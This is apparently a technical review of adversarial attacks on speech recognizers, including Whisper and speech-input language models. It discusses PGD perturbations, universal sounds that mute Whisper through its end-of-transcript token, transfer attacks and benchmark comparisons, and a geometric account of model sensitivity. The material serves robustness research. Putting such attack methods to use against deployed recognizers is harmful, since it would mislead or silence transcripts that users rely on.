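The transcripts are useless in all six cases. The attack is louder than Olivier and Raj's, the languages are different, and the recordings come from volunteers with ordinary microphones, so one can't tell how much each difference contributes to the errors. But large-v3-turbo, which appeared two years after the original models, is just as vulnerable to an attack this loud.

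When WER exceeds 100%, the excess must come from inserted words. In Arabic, Whisper medium added at least 64 words for every 100 the speakers said.

Nafez and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In one, the decoder gets stuck repeating itself, because each repetition makes the next one more likely. In the other, the damaged sound carries so little usable information that the decoder writes fluent text unrelated to the speech. Their example is a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late, for which Whisper wrote a subtitle credit and thanked the audience for watching. Whisper invents the same sort of text when the audio contains no speech, so the attack seems to make the decoder respond to clear speech much as if there were none. They don't report how often each failure occurs, so this example may not be typical.

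A fluent but incorrect transcript is worse for the user than a garbled one, because the user can't tell from reading it that the recognizer has failed.

Once the WER passes 100%, it is a poor way to compare models, because it partly measures how much text each one outputs. In Polish, large-v3-turbo has a higher WER than medium under attack but a lower CER, so which model looks more robust depends on the metric. A model that outputs nothing scores exactly 100%, which looks better than any of these results, although its transcript is no more useful.

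### Why a weak attack can pass for a robust model

Getting Whisper to output a chosen sentence was harder than getting it to make errors. The larger multilingual models needed louder perturbations, with an average SNR of 29.5 dB for medium and 26.6 dB for large. The perturbations for large had about 22 times the energy of noise at 40 dB. Both averages conflict with the paper's own account, because Olivier and Raj say they counted an attack as successful only above 30 dB, and the abstract gives a range of 35 to 45 dB. More importantly, the standard targeted attack worked poorly on Whisper until Olivier and Raj adjusted its loss. If they had tried only the standard version, the same model would have looked fairly resistant to targeted attacks.

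The loss is a difficult part of any attack on a sequence-to-sequence model because it scores each token of the target sentence as if the decoder had already written all the earlier tokens correctly. PGD can therefore lower the loss by making the later words very likely while the first word is still wrong. When the decoder then runs on its own, it starts with a different word and may never produce the later words.

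A failed attack doesn't rule out a better one, so comparing two models by their WER under attack is fair only if the attack is about equally close to the strongest possible attack on each.

A weak attack can make a model look almost immune to adversarial noise when it isn't. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) reports four black-box attacks on Whisper small, with perturbations computed on CTC models. Whisper's WER was about 4% on clean speech and stayed within about 1.5 points of that under all four attacks. But when Olivier and Raj attacked a model of the same size using its own gradients, it got 61.5% of the words wrong.

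According to *Hearing the Unspoken*, Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to correct local damage to the sound. This may well be why noise optimized against a CTC model has so little effect on Whisper. It can't be a general protection, because white-box perturbations succeed against the same decoder. The paper leaves white-box attacks on Whisper to future work.

A model can be vulnerable even to attackers who have no access to it. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) describes a targeted transfer attack that never queries its target while computing the perturbation. It made Whisper large-v3 output each of ten chosen commands, at an average SNR of 23.49 dB. Ten commands are a small sample, and this noise has about 45 times the energy of noise at 40 dB. Still, the result shows that a transfer attack can fail because of a poor choice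 of method or too strict a limit on the noise.

Gradients can also fail in a white-box attack. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked four models that remove background noise from speech. They hid their perturbations under louder parts of the recording and could make all four models produce unintelligible output. Full-SubNet+ was much harder to attack than the rest because its gradients exploded, growing so large that they no longer gave PGD a useful direction. Schwarzer and colleagues expect this protection to be brittle, since earlier research found ways around such obstacles. They also found that model size made little difference to robustness among the four, unlike in Olivier and Raj's results for Whisper.

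Optimizing for the wrong goal also weakens an attack. When Schwarzer and colleagues tried to maximize the squared difference between the model's output and the clean speech, the attack often only stopped the model from removing the background noise, and the words stayed intelligible. They also considered maximizing Whisper's WER on the output. This worked poorly because optimizing against a neural network that scores speech tends to produce noise that changes the network's score without making the speech harder to understand. They settled on a standard intelligibility formula that doesn't use a neural network.

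Schwarzer and colleagues ran each attack for about an hour on a GPU, which allowed 5,000 to 20,000 rounds depending on the model, compared with the 200 rounds that Olivier and Raj used. But more rounds of PGD don't always make a stronger attack. Nafez and colleagues tried eight attacks on a Whisper medium model that they had trained to resist perturbations computed on the public version. PGD with 1,000 rounds was the weakest of the eight in Polish, with a WER of 22.5%, and the strongest in Portuguese, with 25.3%. The attacks differed by only a few points, but none was the strongest in every language. A careful evaluation therefore includes several attacks and uses the most damaging result for each recording.

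Olivier and Raj's evidence that Whisper is vulnerable is solid, because a better attack could only make the results worse for Whisper. Their evidence that larger models are harder to fool is less certain. The trend may be real, or 200 rounds of PGD may come closer to the worst case on a small model than on a large one. The trouble with the targeted attack gives some reason to take the second explanation seriously. Telling the two apart would require running stronger attacks on every model size and seeing whether the gap between small and large models shrinks.

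### One sound for every recording

Later work removed the need to compute new noise for each recording. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a 0.64-second sound for each of eight Whisper models. Playing the sound before an utterance made the model output no text for 97.8% to 99.7% of the test recordings.

The method exploits the special token that the decoder uses to mark the end of a transcript. The optimization searches for a sound that makes this token the most likely first output across a set of training recordings, so that Whisper stops before writing a word. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The optimized sound probably resembles static, and because it plays before the speech, it adds no noise to the words themselves.

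Whisper's other control tokens are vulnerable to similar attacks. Olivier and Raj's universal attack on language detection greatly worsened the multilingual models' transcripts. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina (2024) used a short universal sound to make Whisper translate speech it was supposed to transcribe.

At its full length and loudness, the muting sound works on every model size that Raina and colleagues tested, from tiny to medium. Larger models resist it better than smaller ones, and multilingual models better than English-only ones, but only when the sound has to be shorter or quieter. Raina and colleagues suggest that the more resistant models may have trained on more data. This could explain the multilingual models' advantage but not the larger models', because all the multilingual sizes trained on the same recordings. Olivier and Raj found the reverse for Whisper small, where the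 English-only version did better under attack than the multilingual one. Which model is more robust therefore depends partly on the attack.

A sound that mutes one model on almost any recording may not mute another model. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, found that a sound computed for small.en muted that model on 94.8% of recordings, and one computed for tiny.en muted that model on 80.4%, but neither sound muted the other model on any recording. They ran most of their experiments only once and on a small part of the dataset, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

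## Are the recognizers that cope best with natural noise also the hardest to attack?

Olivier and Raj compared Whisper with only one other recognizer. Finding out whether tolerance of everyday noise and resistance to attack usually go together requires running the same tests on many models from different developers. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for this, *Speech Robust Bench*, with 114 conditions that range from echo to adversarial attacks.

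The breakdown by dataset suggests that natural robustness is a poor predictor of adversarial robustness in either direction. The headline results look like a trade-off, because the model that copes worst with natural conditions loses the least accuracy under attack, but the breakdown doesn't support one.

### How the benchmark scores a model

Most of the natural conditions are artificial changes to clean recordings of audiobooks and TED talks. Shah and colleagues add traffic, music or other voices, simulate room echo, change the speed or pitch, or filter out some frequencies. They also use real recordings of accented speakers, dinner parties and meetings. Some conditions, such as computer-generated voices, are only loosely "natural", but nobody chose any of them to fool a particular model.

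Some of these conditions are much harsher than others, so a plain average of WER degradation would mostly reflect the harshest. Shah and colleagues therefore divide the degradation by an estimate of how badly each condition damages the sound:

$$\text{normalized degradation} = 100 \times \frac{\text{WER degradation}}{\text{estimated loss of sound quality}}$$

The estimate comes from two programs that predict how people would rate a recording. Errors on speech that still sounds good count for more, and a lower score is better. A model's natural score is the equally weighted average of its scores in nine categories of conditions. Two of these categories consist of recordings of dinner parties and meetings, one with near microphones and one with distant microphones, and together they account for almost two thirds of Whisper large-v2's score.

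Both attacks are white-box and untargeted. One runs PGD on each recording, and the other is a universal attack fitted on a separate set of development recordings. Shah and colleagues run each attack at 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB and average the results, so the average includes attacks that anyone would hear.

The attack results are not normalized, because each model faces a different perturbation, whose estimated difficulty would also differ. The natural-noise score and the degradation under attack are therefore in different units, so only the models' rankings can be compared.

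### The headline ranking

The table lists the nine English models in the main results, from best to worst natural score. The last three columns give WER degradation, in points, under the attack that fits a perturbation to each recording. Parakeet and Canary are NVIDIA models. HuBERT, like wav2vec 2.0, learns from unlabelled audio before it trains on transcripts. A transducer processes the audio frame by frame, as a CTC model does, but also uses the text it has already output.

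| Model | Design | Natural score | Attack, average | Attack, audiobooks | Attack, TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | sequence-to-sequence | 13.0 | 53.6 | 43.6 | 63.6 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | transducer | 15.0 | 69.1 | – | – |
| Whisper medium | sequence-to-sequence | 15.4 | 56.6 | 51.9 | 61.3 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | CTC | 15.9 | 71.2 | – | – |
| Canary 1B | sequence-to-sequence | 17.5 | 61.7 | 61.7 | – |
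| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | CTC | 33.5 | 41.0 | 58.0 | 24.0 |
| HuBERT XL | CTC | 33.5 | 36.8 | 54.4 | 19.1 |
| Whisper base | sequence-to-sequence | 33.6 | 88.5 | 96.7 | 80.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | CTC | 42.4 | 31.1 | 44.3 | 17.9 |

Whisper large-v2 ranks first in natural conditions but fourth under attack. Parakeet and Canary are strong in natural conditions and weak under attack, while wav2vec 2.0 large goes from last place to first. A high rank on an ordinary leaderboard doesn't guarantee either kind of robustness. At the time of the tests, Canary led the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking by accuracy on real recordings, and Whisper large-v2 was tenth, but Whisper large-v2 scores better than Canary on both halves of this benchmark.

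Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is +1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Across the nine models, the correlation between the natural score and the average degradation under attack is −0.28. If the two measures were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero almost half the time. The correlation would have to reach about −0.70 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

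Even that overstates the evidence, because these nine models aren't independent. Three are versions of Whisper, two are versions of Parakeet, and the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models learn in similar ways. Removing a single model can also change the result a lot. Whisper base does badly in both tests, and without it the correlation is −0.63.

The correlation changes sign with the kind of attack. It is +0.28 for the attack that uses one perturbation for all recordings. Of the nine recognizers, wav2vec 2.0 large degrades most under this attack, by 16.6 points, and Whisper base degrades least, by 2.7. But a small degradation may only mean that the attack was weak. A different kind of universal attack, the muting sound that Raina and colleagues computed, makes Whisper base transcribe nothing on nearly all recordings.

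### Most of the advantage comes from TED talks

The attack degrades wav2vec 2.0 large and Whisper large-v2 by almost the same amount on audiobooks (44.3 and 43.6 points), but by 17.9 and 63.6 points on TED talks. The advantage of wav2vec 2.0 large in the overall average therefore comes entirely from the TED talks. The same is true of HuBERT XL and the self-trained wav2vec 2.0, which both do worse than Whisper large-v2 on audiobooks.

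Canary's TED talk figures are missing, so its average covers only audiobooks and isn't comparable with averages that include TED talks. On audiobooks alone, Canary is 3.7 points worse than the self-trained wav2vec 2.0, but their headline averages differ by 20.7 points.

Shah and colleagues notice that wav2vec models are harder to attack on TED talks than on audiobooks but don't explain it. The result is odd because one would expect a model to be easier to fool on speech it already transcribes poorly. wav2vec 2.0 large, which was trained on audiobooks, gets 3.0% of the words wrong on clean audiobooks and 16.5% on clean TED talks. PGD may simply have worked less well on the TED talks, in which case a stronger attack would shrink the advantage.

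The full results also include models that the main table leaves out. Fifteen have both a natural score and a result for the recording-specific attack on audiobooks, and the rank correlation between the two is +0.53. For the fifteen with both results on TED talks, it is +0.15. Part of the positive correlation comes from models that do badly at everything, such as SpeechT5, whose WER rises by more than 100 points under attack on audiobooks. But neither dataset shows a trade-off between robustness to natural noise and robustness to attack.

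The agreement on audiobooks doesn't make natural robustness a useful predictor of adversarial robustness either. Whisper small has a much better natural score than wav2vec 2.0 large on these recordings (9.2 against 18.9, where lower is better), but it loses 71.1 points under attack, while wav2vec loses 44.3.

The Spanish results fit this reading. Shah and colleagues tested seven models on Spanish audiobooks and concluded that wav2vec models are again generally more robust to attack than Whisper and Canary. One of the two wav2vec models has the lowest degradation, at 33.8 points, but the larger one loses 71.0 points, more than Whisper large-v2's 65.0. Whisper tiny is missing from the main results, and across the other six models the rank correlation is +0.26, which is again too weak to mean much with so few models.

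Canary's natural score in Spanish also shows how much normalization can distort an average. On accented Spanish, its WER rises by 205 points. Because the recordings sound good, normalization turns this increase into a score of about 700, which brings Canary's average over all seven Spanish categories to 120. Without the accent category, the average would be about 24.

### Model size, training hours and clean accuracy

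Shah and colleagues also looked for traits that robust models share. They fitted straight lines to the results with a method that limits the influence of outliers. Larger models tended to lose less accuracy, both in natural conditions and under attack. This held within the Whisper, Parakeet and wav2vec 2.0 families but not for HuBERT.

Model size explains little of the difference between families. Canary has a billion parameters and wav2vec 2.0 large has 317 million, yet Canary loses 17 points more under attack on audiobooks. Whisper medium is between them in both size and degradation.

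The number of hours of training data had only a minor influence on either kind of robustness. Shah and colleagues see this as somewhat at odds with the common belief that more data makes recognizers robust, but their comparison can't test that belief well. They list at least 563,000 hours for every Whisper model and at most 85,000 for every other model, so a line through these points mostly compares Whisper with the rest. Whisper also includes the tiny and base models, whose small size hurts them in both tests, so their poor results can hide a benefit from more data.

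The hours also aren't equivalent, because the 60,000 listed for HuBERT are almost all unlabelled audio, while Whisper's come with transcripts. The regression therefore shows that one can't predict a model's robustness from its hours of data, but it doesn't show how training the same model on more data would affect its robustness.

Accuracy on clean speech was a better predictor, though mainly of natural robustness. More accurate models also tended to be more robust to attack, but this relationship was much weaker.

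### Are CTC models harder to attack?

When the models are grouped by design, the transducers did best in natural conditions and the CTC models lost the least accuracy under attack. The CTC models may have held up better because they predict each label independently, whereas an early mistake can spoil the rest of a sequence-to-sequence model's transcript.

The two Parakeet models test this explanation better than the group averages do, because they have the same size and training hours and differ mainly in the decoder. If the CTC design protected a model, the CTC version should lose clearly fewer points than the transducer, but it loses slightly more (71.2 against 69.1). This pair doesn't include a sequence-to-sequence model, but it shows that a CTC model can be among the easiest to attack.

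Older work found the opposite. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022), Olivier and Raj concluded that Listen, Attend and Spell, an earlier sequence-to-sequence design, withstood attacks better than CTC models. They also found that wav2vec 2.0 was surprisingly vulnerable to targeted attacks computed on other models, more so than any other architecture studied until then. They suspected that learning from unlabelled audio makes a model susceptible to these transferred attacks. If so, the training that wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT share could help them in one test and hurt them in another.

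Transfer results between model families are also hard to interpret. *Hearing the Unspoken* found that perturbations computed on CTC models barely affected Whisper small, and *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports much the same in the other direction. Most of the attacks it tested using Whisper small's weights left the WER of the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models close to normal. But another method, which changes the speech features that a self-supervised model extracts and then synthesizes new audio from them, did transfer. The CTC models' resistance to most perturbations made for Whisper therefore doesn't show that they are hard to attack.

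### Was every model attacked equally hard?

The ranking under attack also depends on PGD working about equally well on every model, and there is reason to doubt that it did. Shah and colleagues attack each model through its own training loss. A CTC model's loss depends on the probability of the whole transcript, summed over all possible alignments with the audio, while Whisper's loss scores one token at a time. Neither loss is the same as WER, and PGD may raise the loss by making the model more confident in errors it already makes instead of causing new ones. This could happen more often with CTC models than with Whisper, or the reverse.

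Shah and colleagues' attack seems to have done less damage to Whisper than it could have. Their average for large-v2 on audiobooks is 43.6 points. At 40 dB, Olivier and Raj's version of PGD degraded the original large model by roughly 30 points. If Shah and colleagues' attack was as strong at that level, their three louder levels must average only about 48 points, although the loudest, 10 dB, has 32 times the amplitude of 40 dB. Nafez and colleagues degraded Whisper medium by over 100 points at 27 dB. They used other languages and recordings, so the comparison is rough, but a perturbation at 10 dB should be able to do far more damage than these averages imply.

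PGD can also fall short on wav2vec 2.0. *Hearing the Unspoken* describes an attack that must produce its noise while the person is still speaking. The system transcribes the first few seconds of speech and uses a language model to predict the next words. A neural network, trained in advance to raise wav2vec 2.0's loss, then produces noise for three seconds of the speech that follows. At 20 dB, this raised the WER of a large wav2vec 2.0 model from 2.05% to 35.63%.

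With no delay between listening and adding noise, the live attack did more damage than ordinary PGD, which had access to the complete recording and the correct transcript. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so PGD must have missed much better perturbations. The wav2vec models may therefore have degraded little in the benchmark partly because the attack was weak. Since PGD seems to fall short on both model families by unknown amounts, we can't tell from these results which is more robust.

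Averaging over four noise levels also hides how a model's losses change with the loudness of the attack. Suppose one model loses 10, 20, 80 and 100 points as the attack gets louder, and another loses 50, 52, 54 and 54. Both average 52.5 points, but only the first is reasonably safe from faint perturbations. For attacks that a listener shouldn't notice, the result at 40 dB matters most.

One cannot attribute a difference in robustness between Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 to a single cause, because the two families also differ in size, decoder, languages, amount and variety of training data, and whether training used transcripts from the start.

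### Newer recognizers

Recent recognizers often pass the output of a speech encoder to a large language model, which writes the transcript. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* tests seven such or similar systems with a transfer attack. The attacker has no access to the targets and works with four other sets of speech features, including those of Whisper's encoder and HuBERT. For each set $f_k$, the attack tries to make the features of the altered speech point in a different direction from those of the original, by lowering the sum of their cosine similarities:

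$$\sum_k \text{CosSim}\big(f_k(x),\, f_k(x+\delta)\big)$$

A penalty discourages noise that the speech wouldn't mask. The table gives the word error rate (WER) on 200 English recordings. The random noise has about 1.7 times the energy of the attack. iFlytek, Doubao and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-transcribe are commercial services.

| Recognizer | Clean | Random noise, 15.2 dB | Attack, 17.6 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
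| Qwen3-ASR | 1.0% | 1.7% | 37.4% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 1.4% | 3.9% | 103.9% |
| FireRed-ASR | 5.9% | 11.0% | 65.4% |
| Fun-ASR | 1.0% | 2.1% | 63.8% |
| iFlytek | 1.9% | 3.5% | 71.7% |
| Doubao | 3.0% | 2.7% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe | 1.9% | 9.8% | 49.5% |

All seven recognizers cope well or fairly well with random noise, but they all perform much worse under the weaker adversarial noise. The gap that Olivier and Raj found in Whisper therefore also exists in recognizers that appeared years later.

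These seven systems don't show the trade-off in the headline results of Speech Robust Bench. Doubao and Qwen3-ASR lose the least accuracy both in random noise and under attack. But GPT-4o-mini-transcribe, which loses the most in random noise, does better under attack than four of the others. The rank correlation between the two losses is +0.43 here and +0.07 on a second set of English recordings, but seven systems are too few to distinguish either from zero. The random noise is also just hiss, which is only one kind of natural noise.

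The differences between the recognizers under attack seem stable. Doubao had the lowest WER and VibeVoice-ASR the highest on both English sets and on a Chinese one. This may reflect the attack as much as the recognizers, since a system whose encoder resembles the attacker's models will probably make more errors. A white-box attack on each system could produce a different order and would probably do more damage.

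The same attack also casts doubt on the idea that HuBERT is hard to fool. HuBERT was one of the models the attacker had access to, and its WER on the English recordings in the table rose to 189.3%, compared with 125.9% for Whisper. Transcripts with error rates this high are useless, so the difference doesn't show which model is more robust. But HuBERT's good result on TED talks doesn't extend to attacks that target its internal features instead of its CTC loss.

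Language models that accept speech directly are vulnerable too. On one of the English sets, the attack raised the WER of Qwen2-Audio from 3.0% to 97.3%. Four such models, including Gemini 3 Flash, also gave worse answers to questions about attacked recordings. Another language model graded the answers, and the average grade fell from 7.58 to 5.48. The question-answering test has no random-noise control, so it's unclear how much of this drop comes from optimizing the noise.

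## Why does a faint optimized perturbation do the damage of loud random noise?

Recognizers from many developers tolerate random noise but fail under much fainter optimized noise, so the cause is unlikely to be a quirk of Whisper. Most of the gap comes from the size of the input. A recording has so many samples that random noise almost never points in the direction that does the most harm, while an attacker can put all of the noise in that direction. Input size doesn't explain why recognizers are sensitive in that direction at all. The explanations for that are less certain, and most of the evidence for them comes from research on images.

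### A score that depends on 160,000 samples

Consider a very simple recognizer that only has to tell "on" from "off". It treats a recording as a vector $x$ of $d$ samples, multiplies each sample by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

A positive score means "on" and a negative one means "off". Noise $\delta$ of length $r = \lVert \delta \rVert_2$ changes the score by

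$$w \cdot \delta = r\, \lVert w \rVert_2 \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the noise and the weights. An attacker who knows $w$ points the noise straight along it, so that $\cos\theta$ is 1 or −1, and moves the score by $r\lVert w \rVert_2$.

For noise in a random direction, $\cos\theta$ is positive as often as negative and averages zero. If we rotate the axes so that $w$ lies along one of them, $\cos\theta$ is one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. The typical size of $\cos\theta$ is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$, and random noise moves the score by only about $r\lVert w \rVert_2/\sqrt{d}$.

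To do the same damage, random noise needs about $\sqrt{d}$ times the amplitude of the best-chosen perturbation. In decibels, the gap is

$$20 \log_{10} \sqrt{d} = 10 \log_{10} d$$

Ten seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second gives $d$ = 160,000, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 400 and the gap is about 52 dB. The gap grows slowly with recording length, from 42 dB for one second to 57 dB for thirty.

The factor arises because the effects of individual samples add up in the optimized perturbation but mostly cancel in random noise. Each of the 160,000 samples in the optimized perturbation moves the score slightly in the same direction, whereas in random noise about half raise the score and half lower it. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) established this relation between random and worst-case noise for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*.

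### Why the match with Whisper is only rough

Whisper large made about as many errors with white noise at 0 dB as with a perturbation at 40 dB. The linear estimate of this gap, 52 dB, has the right order of magnitude but is 12 dB too high, a factor of four in amplitude. There are several reasons not to expect a closer match.

A transcript involves many decisions, and each one depends mostly on a short stretch of audio. Suppose each word depends on 0.4 seconds, or 6,400 samples. An attack that spoils every word must divide its perturbation among these stretches, and within each stretch its advantage over random noise is only $\sqrt{6400} = 80$, or 38 dB. That is close to the measured gap, but it doesn't confirm the explanation, because a stretch of 0.1 seconds would give 32 dB and a stretch of one second 42 dB. Whisper's encoder and decoder also connect words that are far apart, so no single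 length is right.

White noise at 0 dB is also far too loud for a linear approximation to be accurate. Whisper's spectrogram measures energy, and random noise adds energy to every frequency band on average, filling the pauses and covering weak consonants. These effects don't cancel the way random contributions do in a linear score. Random noise should therefore do more damage than the formula predicts, which narrows the gap between random and optimized perturbations.

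PGD may also miss the most damaging perturbation, in which case the true gap is wider than 40 dB. The gap differs between Whisper large, Whisper small and SpeechBrain's model, even though all three received the same kind of input.

The type of random noise also matters. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, extended the analysis to sparse noise and correlated Gaussian noise. In the linear model, Gaussian noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ typically moves the score by $\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$. Noise concentrated at the frequencies the recognizer relies on therefore does more harm than white noise of the same total energy. Pub chatter is probably noise of this kind, since it is mostly speech.

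The dimension argument therefore accounts for a gap of tens of decibels, but it can't predict which of two recognizers is more robust.

### Decision boundaries that are nearly flat

Whisper isn't linear, so the argument must also cover nonlinear models. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer changes. For a linear score, this boundary is flat, and the smallest adversarial perturbation is as long as the distance from the input to the boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the factor of $\sqrt{d}$ still holds, up to a constant, if the boundary curves only slightly.

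They measure curvature by the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary without crossing it. A flat boundary has room for a ball of any size, and the ball shrinks as the boundary bends more sharply. Their condition is very strict for noise in a single random direction. With $d$ = 160,000, the radius must be at least 800,000 times the distance from the input to the boundary. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that violates it may still show the same gap.

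Their theorem also covers noise that is partly random and partly chosen. Suppose an attacker is limited to a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space and finds the best perturbation within it. That perturbation has to be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the best one overall. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs only ten times the amplitude. That is a 20 dB increase, so in a ten-second recording the attacker's advantage over random noise falls from 52 dB to 32 dB.

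This helps explain why attacks on speech still work under extra restrictions, such as Qin and colleagues' requirement that louder speech mask the perturbation. The directions that masking allows aren't a random subspace, so the exact formula doesn't apply, but an attacker with thousands of dimensions to choose from doesn't need all of them.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the theorem on four image classifiers, with 1,000 images each. When the attacker controlled between a quarter and a hundredth of the dimensions, the length of the perturbation needed was on average within 10% of the prediction. The larger images had a $\sqrt{d}$ of about 400, the same as ten seconds of audio. These results support the idea that the boundaries of real networks are nearly flat near ordinary inputs. The experiments didn't include a speech recognizer, and a model that outputs a sequence of tokens has many boundaries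 instead of one.

### From the error rate in noise to the nearest error

If a model's decision boundary is flat, we can use the model's error rate in random noise to calculate the distance from an input to the boundary. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this relation in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to argue that adversarial examples are no closer to the original inputs than the error rate in noise would lead us to expect.

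Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every sample. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and this part is itself Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many samples there are. If the boundary is at distance $D$, the model makes an error whenever this part exceeds $D$. The probability of an error is therefore $p = \Phi(-D/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

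$$D = -\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For ten seconds of audio, the whole noise vector typically has length $\sigma\sqrt{d} = 400\sigma$. The table compares this length with the distance to the boundary at different error rates.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the boundary | Gain over a 10% error rate | Typical noise length divided by the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | | 312 |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 5.2 dB | 172 |
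| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 7.6 dB | 129 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 11.4 dB | 84 |

Reducing the error rate in noise from 10% to 0.1% is a large improvement for a user, but it moves the error boundary less than 8 dB farther away. The Gaussian distribution falls off so steeply that this small shift removes nearly all the random errors. Even a model that fails on only one noisy copy in a million has an error 84 times closer to the clean recording than the noise it tolerates.

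Noise tolerance does help against adversarial perturbations in this model. If a recognizer keeps the same error rate when the noise becomes 10 dB louder, its boundary must be 10 dB farther away. But noise can only get so loud before nobody can make out the words. To withstand every perturbation 40 dB quieter than the speech, a recognizer would need a boundary at least a hundredth of the speech's length away. For noise as loud as the speech, $\sigma$ is 1/400 of that length, so the boundary would be at $4\sigma$ and the error rate would be about 1 in 30,000. Whisper large gets about a third of the words wrong in such noise.

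The formula also makes Whisper small's results harder to explain. The model tolerates white noise much better than SpeechBrain's model, so its decision boundary should be farther away, yet it does hardly any better under adversarial attack. This mismatch suggests that some of Whisper's noise tolerance comes from something other than a boundary that is farther away in every direction, though error rates at a single noise level aren't enough to express the mismatch in decibels.

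Ford and colleagues tested the relation on image classifiers. For each image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most of the distances they found were close to those predicted for a flat boundary. For one panda photograph, the formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the nearest error of a particular kind, and their attack found one at 0.189.

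Training on Gaussian noise moderately improved the image classifiers' adversarial robustness, which fits the formula. Errors on noisy images were also hard to eliminate. A classifier trained on noisy versions of small photographs reached 99.9% accuracy on its training images but only 77.5% on new images with the same noise.

Adversarially trained models were exceptions to the relation, with boundaries somewhat farther away than their noise tolerance predicted. One such model, trained on handwritten digits, resisted small perturbations but showed no gain in noise robustness, which Ford and colleagues attribute to a boundary that isn't flat. Good results in Gaussian noise also don't extend to all natural conditions. When contrast was heavily reduced, an adversarially trained classifier got 55% of the images right, compared with 85% for an ordinary one. For speech, one therefore shouldn't apply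 the formula to accents or unfamiliar microphones.

### What holds for every model

Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to give a result that doesn't assume a flat boundary. For any model that makes errors on a fraction $p$ of the noisy versions of an input, with $p$ below one half, the median distance from a noisy version to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. This limit equals the distance given earlier for a flat boundary, so no other shape with the same error rate can have a larger median distance.

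Suppose white noise at 20 dB causes an error in 1% of the noisy copies of a ten-second recording. The noise has a tenth of the speech's Euclidean norm, so its standard deviation per sample, $\sigma$, is 1/4,000 of that norm, and $2.33\sigma$ is about 1/1,700 of it. For at least half of the noisy copies, some further perturbation about 65 dB below the speech must then cause an error. A different architecture or training method can avoid this only if it makes fewer errors in the noise.

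The theorem applies to noisy copies of a recording, but not to the clean recording itself. A model could be correct everywhere within a ball around the clean recording and wrong everywhere outside it. Nearly all noise vectors have a length very close to $400\sigma$, so a ball with a radius of about $401\sigma$ gives an error rate of about 10%. Most noisy copies are then only about $1\sigma$ from an error, as the theorem requires. But the clean recording is $401\sigma$ from an error, so even a perturbation as long as typical noise can't cause one. Errors in noise therefore don't prove that a clean recording has an adversarial example nearby. That conclusion also requires the boundary to be nearly flat, which has to be tested empirically.

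The theorem also doesn't guarantee safety, because random noise can miss a thin region of errors right beside the clean recording. Turning noise tolerance into a guarantee requires changing how the model is run, as randomized smoothing does.

### What the average loss leaves free

Because of geometry, a given sensitivity produces a large gap between the effects of optimized and random perturbations, but training determines how sensitive the model is. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the recordings in the dataset, and this average contains almost no information about how the model responds to changes in some input directions.

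In the linear recognizer, one can see this from the gradient. If $\ell$ is the loss as a function of the score, its gradient with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_w\, \ell(s(x)) = \ell'(s(x))\; x$$

Every training step therefore changes $w$ only along the recordings. If no recording has a component in some direction, training never changes the weight in that direction. The weight keeps its random starting value, which does no harm on ordinary audio but can be exploited by an attacker. If the recordings vary only slightly in that direction, training corrects the weight slowly.

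Background hiss in web audio has a component in every direction, but the component in any one direction is tiny. If the hiss in a ten-second recording is 20 dB below the speech, its component along a given direction is typically another 52 dB lower, or 72 dB below the speech. An attack 40 dB below the speech can put 40 times that amplitude into a single direction. Training on such hiss would therefore hardly penalize a sensitivity that an attacker can easily exploit.

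More varied training recordings include more accents, rooms, microphones and background chatter, which the model has to handle to keep its average loss low. A PGD perturbation depends on the trained model's weights, so recordings made before training almost certainly would not contain it. This plausibly explains why training on 680,000 hours of audio could make a model much more robust to natural noise but only slightly more robust to adversarial perturbations.

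The argument is exact only for the linear model. In Whisper, all directions share the same weights, so learning about one affects many others, and the network may become less sensitive even in directions absent from its training data. The attacks on Whisper show that any such reduction is too small to make the model safe, but they don't show whether the remaining sensitivity was learned or is left over from initialization.

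### Predictive but fragile features

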